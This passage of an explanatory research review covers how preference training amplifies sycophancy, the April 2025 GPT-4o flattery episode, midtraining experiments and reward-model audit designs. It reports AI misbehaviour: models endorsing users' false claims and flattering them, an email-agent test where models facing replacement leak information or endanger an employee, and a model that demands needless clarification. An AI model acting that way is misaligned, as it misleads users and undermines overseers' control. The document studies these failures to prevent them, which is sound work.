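| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. These figures do not control for other attributes, so they do not measure the weight people gave to agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if people prefer agreement for good reasons in a dataset full of valid claims, a model trained on it can learn to associate agreement with reward in general. They did not train models on the three datasets to test this.

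### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

Optimisation can turn a small weight on agreement into a large change in behaviour, as it did with the robot arm that learned to spin. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of this effect. They assume that training works perfectly, which means that it changes the probability of each answer y from P₀(y) to

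Pₜ(y) = P₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z.

Here r(y) is the learned score, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and t is the strength of optimisation. At t = 0 the chatbot is unchanged. (In the DPO formula given earlier, t is 1/β.)

Let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The share of agreeing answers after training is

mean of A under Pₜ = Σ P₀(y) A(y) exp(t r(y)) / Σ P₀(y) exp(t r(y)).

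To find how fast this share rises, differentiate it with respect to t. Differentiating exp(t r) brings down a factor of r, and the quotient rule then gives

rate of change = mean(A × r) − mean(A) × mean(r),

which is the covariance of agreement and reward. At t = 0 the means are those of the starting chatbot. So when training begins, agreement rises if the starting chatbot's agreeing answers tend to score higher than its other answers.

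For a yes-or-no attribute the covariance has a simpler form. Let p be the share of agreeing answers at the start, m₁ their mean score and m₀ the mean score of the rest. Then mean(A × r) is p m₁, and mean(r) is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, so

covariance = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a chatbot that almost never endorses a falsehood, so training changes such a chatbot very little at first.

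For example, suppose a user makes a false claim, the chatbot endorses it 20% of the time, and endorsements score 1 on average while corrections score 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so raising t from 0 to 0.1 should raise the endorsement rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Under stronger optimisation, the effect depends on more than the average scores. The table compares two cases with the same averages. Every endorsement scores 1 in both cases. In the first, every correction scores 0.5, and in the second, a tenth of the corrections are excellent and score 5 while the rest score 0.

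| Strength of optimisation, t | Endorsements if all corrections score 0.5 | Endorsements if a tenth of corrections score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 75% | about 0% |

In the second case, strong optimisation favours the few excellent corrections, so the chatbot stops endorsing the claim. If a few endorsements scored very high instead, strong optimisation would lead the chatbot to endorse it. Picking the best of N answers works in much the same way, and a larger N gives the top scores more weight.

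If answers differ only in agreement and correctness, the gap m₁ − m₀ for a false claim is w₁ − w₂. A reward model can therefore give agreement some undeserved weight and still make a chatbot less sycophantic, but more slowly than it should. This may help explain a mixed result from Sharma and colleagues. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made a chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake about who wrote a poem. The chatbot was still more sycophantic than when the researchers told the same reward model to value truthfulness. However, two of their three measures of sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

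Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average score to the judges' preferences. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and data are unlimited, the gap for each prompt equals the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. This happens if nine in ten of them beat a correcting answer 60% of the time and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall.

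This theorem covers biased judges but not correlated attributes. It lets each prompt have its own scores, so a preference for agreeing with users who are right cannot affect the scores for users who are wrong. Real reward models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference for agreement learned on true claims can spread to false ones even if the judges are unbiased.

### Measured gaps and a proposed penalty

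Shapira and colleagues tested how often three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, score agreement with the user above accuracy. In their prompts, a user suggests an answer to a factual question or challenges the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

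The sign of the gap predicted whether optimisation would increase or reduce sycophancy. When the best of N answers from another chatbot was picked, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where supportive answers scored higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The supportive and accurate answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length, and the researchers did not control for this. In one of the paper's prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes those prompts, some of the preference for agreement was appropriate.

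Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops endorsements from becoming more common is

(1/t) × log(M₁/M₀),

or zero if this is negative, where M₁ and M₀ are the starting chatbot's average values of exp(t × r) for endorsements and corrections. In the first case in the table above, the penalty is 0.5 points at every t, exactly the gap between the scores. In the second case at t = 1, no penalty is necessary.

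Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the chatbot closest to the result of ordinary training, among all those that endorse the claim no more often than the starting chatbot. In the example, it keeps endorsements at 20% but does not reduce them. They have not tested the penalty. Developers using it would have to detect both false claims and endorsements reliably during training. If a detector misclassified true claims as false, the penalty would train the chatbot to contradict users who are right.

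### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began replacing it with an earlier version on 28 April.

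OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that desirable aims, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects, and promised to make the model less sycophantic by changing its training and general instructions.

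The journalist Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had found the model "slightly off". According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that developers should test for behaviour and personality problems as they would for any safety risk. Asking users to rate single answers would be a poor test for sycophancy, because it measures the same short-term approval that training had overemphasised.

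Shapira and colleagues consider OpenAI's account of the episode consistent with their mechanism. They also conjecture that preference data reward agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena votes both come from the person who wrote the prompt. But OpenAI's statement that it overemphasised short-term feedback does not establish that users rated agreeing answers higher, or that the model confused agreement with correctness. OpenAI could test this by comparing the ratings of answers that agree with false claims and answers that correct the same claims, and by training the update with and without those ratings.

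### Sycophancy from neutral-looking comparisons

Preference data can also make a chatbot more sycophantic even when the data doesn't reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, and objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

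The roughly 260,000 training comparisons contain no obvious cause of the sycophancy. Only 11 of them involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a chatbot giving in to a mistaken objection. A language model classified about 6% of preferred answers and about 6% of rejected answers as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. If the model had learned from these examples how to treat false claims, it should have become less sycophantic.

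Blank and colleagues attribute the change to the models that generated the answers. In nearly half of the comparisons, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In the same test, the larger model abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. Training on these comparisons alone raised the rate at which OLMo abandoned correct answers to more than a third, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-generating models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

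That correlation may partly reflect answer quality, because the larger model in a pair usually writes better answers. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had similar sycophancy rates, 5.3% and 6.7%. Yet training OLMo to prefer the larger model's answers raised its rate to 24.5%, and training it to prefer the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%. The pair's difference in sycophancy cannot explain this, since the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. Results from a pair of OLMo 2 models support the researchers' explanation better. The larger model was less sycophantic, at 27.1% against 46.4%. Training to prefer its answers left the trained model at 11.9%, while training to prefer the smaller model's raised the rate to 17.9%.

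The increase also appeared only when the user objected without proposing another answer. When the user named a wrong option, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so this rate had almost no room to rise.

Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious comparisons hardly reduced the sycophancy, so whatever the trained model learned seems to be spread thinly through the data. Blank and colleagues suggest taking both answers in a comparison from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by letting a judge choose among answers from many models. Tülu 3, whose developers built their comparisons with such a judge, abandoned correct answers slightly less often after DPO than before.

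AI judges can introduce their own preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for this. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising instructions and 36.9% with the suppressing ones. They had picked values likely to have this effect, so the three-point difference does not show how common the problem is.

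The same study found a larger effect that required no training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

### Estimating the weight on honesty against kindness

Most of these experiments count how often a chatbot agrees with the user. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how language models weigh being informative against being kind. It uses scenarios from an earlier study of people. In one, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the expert's rating of the cake out of five stars and chooses the expert's reply from eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". An honest remark about a five-star cake is also kind, but honesty and kindness conflict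 when the cake gets one star.

The researchers explained the choices with a psychological model of polite speech, in which each remark has the score

w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation.

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener would infer on average. Self-presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. This projected balance is a separate number, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The higher a remark's score, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

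The weights determine how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another. If w₁ is twice w₂ and self-presentation does not change, making the listener 2.7 times as likely to infer the true rating offsets suggesting a rating two stars lower.

In the earlier study, people's projected balance was 0.49 when they were asked to be informative and 0.37 when they were asked to be kind. Similar instructions shifted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same direction, but much further. When told to make the listener feel good, the models gave less weight to informativeness and more to self-presentation. Without such instructions, versions that reasoned before answering projected about 0.2 more honesty on the same scale than versions that did not.

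These weights are rough estimates. On held-out choices, the fitted model's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The scenarios are also about what an expert would say about a cake, and those answers may not predict whether a chatbot will correct its user.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on informativeness, and those trained on HH-RLHF put more weight on kindness. The choice of starting model may have mattered more, as it did for the value biases that Christian and colleagues found in reward models. Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama did, even after both were trained on the same comparisons.

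## Cheese preferences and the values a model infers from them

In the study of honesty and kindness, Qwen and Llama learned from the same comparisons but ended up weighting the two values differently. If the starting model partly determines what is learned where the data are ambiguous, a developer can try to prepare the model beforehand so that it extrapolates as intended. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

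### One set of preferences, two explanations

A language model first learns from a huge body of text (pretraining) and later from examples of good answers (fine-tuning). Li and colleagues add a stage in between called midtraining. They write a model spec, which describes how the model should behave and why, and train the model on many artificial documents that discuss the spec.

Suppose a developer wants a model that favours affordable things, but has only chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American than Brie. The transcripts are therefore consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or no wider value.

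The researchers wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American things. They midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese transcripts. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Control copies, which were midtrained on the same documents and received general instruction training without the cheese transcripts, showed the intended values less strongly.

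The transcripts were demonstrations for the model to imitate, with no comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about how a chatbot extrapolates from stated preferences, but only indirect evidence about reward models. It also measured each value with separate questions, so it shows which attribute gained weight but not how much more either copy would pay for an American product.

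### How much the documents changed the lesson

Documents that praise affordability could make a model favour cheap things without changing what it learns from the cheese. To separate these effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

(both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither),

where each term is how often a model expressed the value after that training. If the documents raise the figure by 15 points with or without the cheese transcripts, the result is zero. A positive result means that the documents and the transcripts did more together than their separate effects would predict.

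| Model | Affordability (points, 95% interval) | Liking for American things (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

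The average is about 5 points for affordability and 6 for America, but the results vary so much between models that a developer could not rely on either. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the copies given documents about America expressed more pro-American views without the cheese transcripts than with them. OLMo's positive result therefore means only that the transcripts lowered these views less in the copy given the documents.

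The intervals understate the uncertainty in this replication, because it used one training run per condition and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. The measure is also strict, since documents that instil a value by themselves have still steered the model, even if the cheese data added nothing. But the more interesting claim, that an explanation changes what a model learns from ambiguous data, held clearly in only about half the cases.

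### The case for relying on prior knowledge

The optimistic view also applies to preferences about things other than cheese. Pretraining data includes many reviews, complaints and arguments in which people explain what they want and what they would give up for it. When several trade-offs fit a set of comparisons, a pretrained model may therefore favour the ones people actually make. Even without hotel comparisons to learn from, it might predict that guests don't choose hotels by street number. A short explanation could then be enough for it to identify which of several familiar values a developer has in mind.

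When attributes are correlated, a model's estimate of their weights can depend mostly on its prior knowledge. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of the difference between two weights that has a standard error of 0.2, and then learns from 800 comparisons. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the comparisons alone give a standard error of about 0.1, and the best combined estimate puts 20% of its weight on the prior. At a correlation of 0.9, the comparisons give a standard error of about 0.32, and the prior gets 71%. A good prior would therefore make up for most of the precision lost to correlation, but the same data would barely correct a bad one. Neural networks do not carry out this calculation, but pretraining probably affects them in a similar way.

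A harder test by Li and colleagues provides the best evidence for this view. In it, a model acts as a company's email agent, learns that it might be replaced, and can leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so the models had to generalise far beyond it. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning, cut the rates to 48% and 14%.

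Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of data. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on written reasoning caught up with midtraining at the largest amounts of data, as we would expect if prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce.

Other work is consistent with this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more positive writing about AI to the pretraining text improved a model's behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through later training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

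These results make it plausible that models often extrapolate sensibly. But the cheese experiment only weakly supports trusting a model's own guess, because the same model accepted whichever explanation it was given. A developer who writes down the wrong explanation may therefore end up with a model that has the wrong value.

### When a few conflicting examples decide

Baines and colleagues also built a test in which the two possible motives conflict. A model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a Charter, which ranks crews by rules about skill, workload and waiting time and never mentions cost. Another set describes dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, and tested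 it on voyages where they pointed to different ones.

In other versions, they replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with examples in which the motives conflicted. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they tested, chose the Charter's crew.

| Documents in midtraining | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
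| Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

The first column of results is stronger evidence for steering than the cheese experiment, because the documents moved the model's choices from 5% to 90% with identical fine-tuning data. But 164 fine-tuning examples were enough to bring a model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter down to 13%. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so these 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between them.

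The documents still had some effect. Among models trained on the 164 examples favouring the Charter, those trained earlier on documents about profit followed it 38% of the time, compared with 77% for those trained earlier on unrelated text. Up to 38% of the answers from the profit-trained models were unreadable, so their figures are less precise. In a partial replication of the email-agent experiment, the effect of midtraining was more robust to conflicting data. With 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicting the spec, harmful actions in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining.

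A developer could easily miss the reversal because the 90% model and the 13% model differed only in their assignments. When the researchers asked about the Charter in conversation, the two models knew its rules about equally well and expressed much the same preference for rules over profit.

About half of the documents worked through a specific assignment, and these examples may also have caused some of the steering. In Gemma-3-12B, a mix of documents with and without worked examples raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, but the same amount of text without worked examples raised it only to 37%. Explanations did help, but much less than the headline result implies.

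### Attempts on larger models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied the method to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. They used documents and example conversations to try to instil a list of positive traits, and did not repeat the cheese test. Midtraining improved results on most of their safety measures, often on top of the gains from the conversations, but it took many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could recall the traits when asked about good values but did not reliably show them in conversation.

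One failure came from example conversations the team wrote to teach the model when to act on its own. In these examples, the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 was. The examples nearly always paired a vague request with a clarifying question, so they gave little evidence of when a question is not worth the user's time.

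OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, and another copy on ones in which they behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter. After reasoning training, however, they did not differ significantly on average in realistic tasks with tools. This suggests that documents alone have little effect far from their subject matter. The experiment included no safety training after the documents, so it does not test whether an explanation helps a model interpret later examples.

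### Forty-nine values, trained one at a time

If prior knowledge guides extrapolation, training a model on one value should also change related values in sensible ways. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They then used a language model to search six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a given value better than the other. The search produced 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, with no pair used twice.

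For each value, the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of each of four base models. They trained a second set of copies by imitation, on artificial conversations. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

When Qwen-3-8B was trained on one value with DPO, its adherence to that value rose by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale. Its adherence to the other values rose or fell by an average of 10 points, and the largest fall was 70 points. Each of these other values appears in about 340 scenarios but conflicts with the trained value in only five or six of them. Most of the movement must therefore have come from changes in how the model resolved conflicts between two values that the training had not targeted.

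Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such side effects. Training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic, less accurate, and more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Another study found that training models on a variety of beneficial values made them more validating and sycophantic.

Some of these shifts probably come from the training data rather than from how models connect values. A pair chosen because one answer is more candid may also differ in length, warmth or caution, and the selection did not control for these differences. The published correlations allow a rough check. The pattern of shifts correlates at about 0.9 between different base models trained by the same method on the same data, but at about 0.65 between DPO and imitation, which used different data. Data and method together therefore mattered more than the base model, although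 their separate effects are unknown because both changed at once.

### Predicting the side effects

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a developer could predict the shifts before training. One method compares written descriptions of the values. Another uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each value, they averaged the activations for answers that followed it and subtracted the average for answers that went against it. Two values count as similar if their differences point in similar directions.

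Similarity of activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the shifts, compared with 0.05 for similarity of descriptions. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing about which values move together by comparing their descriptions. Sentence embeddings of example answers did much better than descriptions, though not as well as activations, which suggests that values are connected mainly through the behaviour they produce. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found a generally positive correlation between value changes predicted from a model's internals and the actual changes.

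A correlation of 0.45 is still modest. If the quantities are roughly normally distributed, the method would correctly identify the larger of two shifts about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty. This limits any similarity-based method to a correlation of 0.89, or about 86% on the same measure, so most of the predictable variation remains unexplained. A rank correlation also does not measure the size of a shift in points, and a developer would care most about the few very large falls. Computing the activations from the actual training pairs hardly improved the predictions.

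Similar activations did help predict how firmly a model holds several values at once. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated one of the six. Models whose six values had more similar activations were more likely to go back to answering as they were trained to, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

### What a written reason leaves out

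Suppose cream cheese is £2 cheaper than Brie and scores one point lower for taste. Someone who chooses it "because it is affordable" has told us that saving £2 matters more to them than one point of taste. Each pound is therefore worth more than half a point to them, but they would make the same choice and give the same reason whether it was worth 0.6 points or 60. At 0.6, they would refuse to give up two points of taste to save £3, whereas at 60 they would buy the cheapest food in the shop however bad it tasted.

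Baines and colleagues come closest to measuring what a model does with such a gap. In their main test, the Charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. They then fixed this ratio at several values. A model trained on documents about the Charter and on ambiguous assignments followed the Charter about equally often at every ratio, as if no saving could justify breaking a rule. The Charter ignores cost, so it sets no price at which a dispatcher should stop following it.

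The 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew produced a different pattern. Models trained on them followed the Charter much less often as the crew it required became more expensive, which looks like an exchange rate between rules and money. The training data did not teach such a rate, since the documents described dispatchers who aim to apply the Charter exactly and the conflicting examples always chose the lowest price. The apparent rate may partly reflect poor arithmetic, because a model trying to save money could overlook a small saving more easily than a large one.

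Liu and colleagues' training data had the same gap. The labels recorded which answer better followed a given value, and the instructions used to generate the artificial conversations told the assistant to put that value above everything else. When values conflicted, the trained models still had to trade them off, and they did so at rates that no person had chosen.

Documents can describe trade-offs as well as values. The document that worked best for Google DeepMind explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to follow them, though the team did not test how much this contributed. None of these studies tested a document that states an exchange rate, such as that the Charter's crew is worth up to 20% more than the cheapest. If written explanations can teach exchange rates, a model given that document should switch to the cheapest crew when the Charter's crew costs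 more than about 20% extra, even on voyages unlike any in its training data.

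## Data designs that expose a wrong trade-off before deployment

A document that stated an exchange rate between attributes would give a developer a number to test a model against. Most preference data include no such rate, so an audit has to measure how both the model and people trade one attribute for another. Measuring the model's rate is quick, because a reward model can score thousands of options in minutes. Measuring people's rate requires them to judge options whose attributes conflict. Several common designs omit this second measurement, so they can show that a model relies on an attribute but not whether it relies on it too much.

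### Removing or reversing the correlation

The simplest design changes how attributes vary together in the test. The developer rates each answer on the attributes of interest, assembles pairs in which those attributes are uncorrelated or in conflict, and has people label the pairs. The developer then compares the model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on a matched test.

A well-known example comes from models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set MNLI, a sentence that shares many words with another is more likely to follow from it. The test set HANS breaks this link. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an early language model, on MNLI. BERT scored about 84% on a matched test and 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa, which had more thorough pretraining, scored 74% on HANS after the same training. The flaw in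 the data therefore harmed BERT much more than RoBERTa, a difference that only testing each model could reveal.

A test set that reverses the training correlation exposes some faults clearly but can pass a model with the opposite fault. Suppose people care about thoroughness and not length, and a developer has overcorrected a length bias, so the model gives thoroughness a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.5. If differences are normally distributed and the labels contain no errors, this model ranks 95% of pairs correctly when the two attributes correlate at −0.9, because the more thorough answer is then usually the shorter one. It ranks 88% correctly at a correlation of 0.9 and 85% when the attributes are uncorrelated. A developer who can run only one of these tests should probably remove the correlation instead of reversing it.

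The main drawback is that people must label the conflicting pairs. Even a model with the right weights normally loses some accuracy on these pairs, as in the truthfulness experiment. The design also misses any attribute that the developer did not think to rate.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Existing answers may not include enough conflicting pairs, so developers often have a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute. The rewriter usually changes other things too. The study of length, jargon and three other attributes described earlier limited this problem by comparing two rewrites with each other. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains when such a comparison works and tests it.

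Their method has the rewriter flip an attribute and then flip it back. It compares the first rewrite with the second and ignores the original. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos to reviews that did, so that the two attributes went together. GPT-4o fixed the typos whenever it rewrote a review, although its instructions were to change nothing else. One review received these scores from a reward model:

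| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points when we compare the original with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

More generally, let a be the effect of the attribute and u the effect of everything else in the original that the rewriter might alter. Let v₁ and v₂ be the corresponding effects in the two rewrites. The three scores, apart from a shared constant, are a + u, v₁ and a + v₂, so

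original − first rewrite = a + (u − v₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = a + (v₂ − v₁).

If the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution in both directions, v₁ and v₂ are equal on average and cancel over many answers. The proof also assumes that the side effects add to the score without changing the attribute's effect.

As Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In leading reward models, they then found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of average scores suggested. One model, built to correct another's biases, reduced the length bias by less than that comparison implied and may have started to penalise complexity.

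RATE is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But its first assumption may fail for length, because shortening an answer deletes facts and lengthening it again may add different facts or padding. RATE also measures only the model, so to compare the model's trade-offs with people's, the developer would need people to judge the same pairs of rewrites. The model's own exchange rate between two attributes is hard to infer from their RATE estimates, because each estimate depends on how much the rewriter changed the attribute.

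### Hotels with randomised attributes

Randomised profiles give each attribute known levels, as orthogonal surveys in transport economics do, but here a language model makes the choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) audited 12 models this way. On each trial, a model read a traveller's request and five invented hotel descriptions, then recommended one hotel. The researchers randomised seven attributes and the order of the list, and used three kinds of traveller and nine versions of the prompt. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment. The researchers fixed the design, hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

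| Change to a hotel | Change in its chance of recommendation (points) | Equivalent price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | $126 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | not applicable |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | $33 |
| First in the list instead of later | +2.9 | $12 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | $6 |
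| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | $0.50 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 | −$7 |

Baig and colleagues calculated the exchange rates in the last column by dividing each effect by the average effect of a dollar, 0.25 points (30.0 points over $120). But the first $60 increase in price lowered a hotel's chances by 21.4 points, and the next $60 lowered them by only 8.7. The certificate is worth about $33 at the first rate and about $80 at the second. The audit therefore establishes the effect of each change much more firmly than its dollar value.

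The researchers found no effect of management replies, and an equivalence test ruled out any effect of 1.5 points or more, the threshold for an effect large enough to matter.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. The certificate's effect ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel in the list an advantage of about 26 points. Asking a model for its reasons would not have replaced the experiment. The stated reasons roughly matched the measured weights, but the models almost never mentioned list position, and one model cited hotel chains in up to 55% of its reasons although the panel gave chains very little weight.

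This design needs no human labels, and the audit took about 61,000 model calls. Without human choices for comparison, however, it cannot show that $46 is the wrong price for an environmental certificate. Baig and colleagues consider the certificate overweighted because it mattered less to travellers in earlier studies, but those travellers were choosing between different hotels. Giving people the same cards would have allowed a direct comparison.

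### Combinations that hardly ever occur

Varying attributes independently makes their weights easy to estimate, but it produces options that people would rarely meet. If the score is a weighted sum, this does no harm, because the weights are the same for every combination. But if the effect of one attribute depends on another, its average effect depends on which combinations the test contains. In the hotel audit, for example, a high rating mattered more when it came from many reviews.

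In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalyse an experiment in which 1,583 people each saw ten pairs of invented candidates for Congress and chose one from each pair. The candidates' attributes were independent, so two-thirds of the Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. The original study found that being a woman had almost no effect on a candidate's chance of being chosen. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the candidates to resemble real legislators, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. They attribute the original result to the large number of unrealistic candidates.

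They propose three ways to draw more realistic profiles:

- Draw whole profiles from the real distribution. This keeps the real correlations, so it suits forecasts better than it separates entangled weights.
- Draw each attribute independently, but with its real frequency. This requires less information, and gives the right average effects as long as no three attributes interact.
- Draw the main attributes evenly and independently, and the background attributes from their real distribution.

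The third option suits an audit of a reward model. The developer can vary clarity and thoroughness independently while taking topics, languages and user requests from real conversations.

Reweighting existing comparisons is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it wastes much of the data. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

At a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of pairs are in conflict. Reweighting 1,000 labelled pairs so that conflicts count for half the total weight reduces the effective sample size to about 480. Most of the conflicts will also be small, so they reveal less about the exchange rate.

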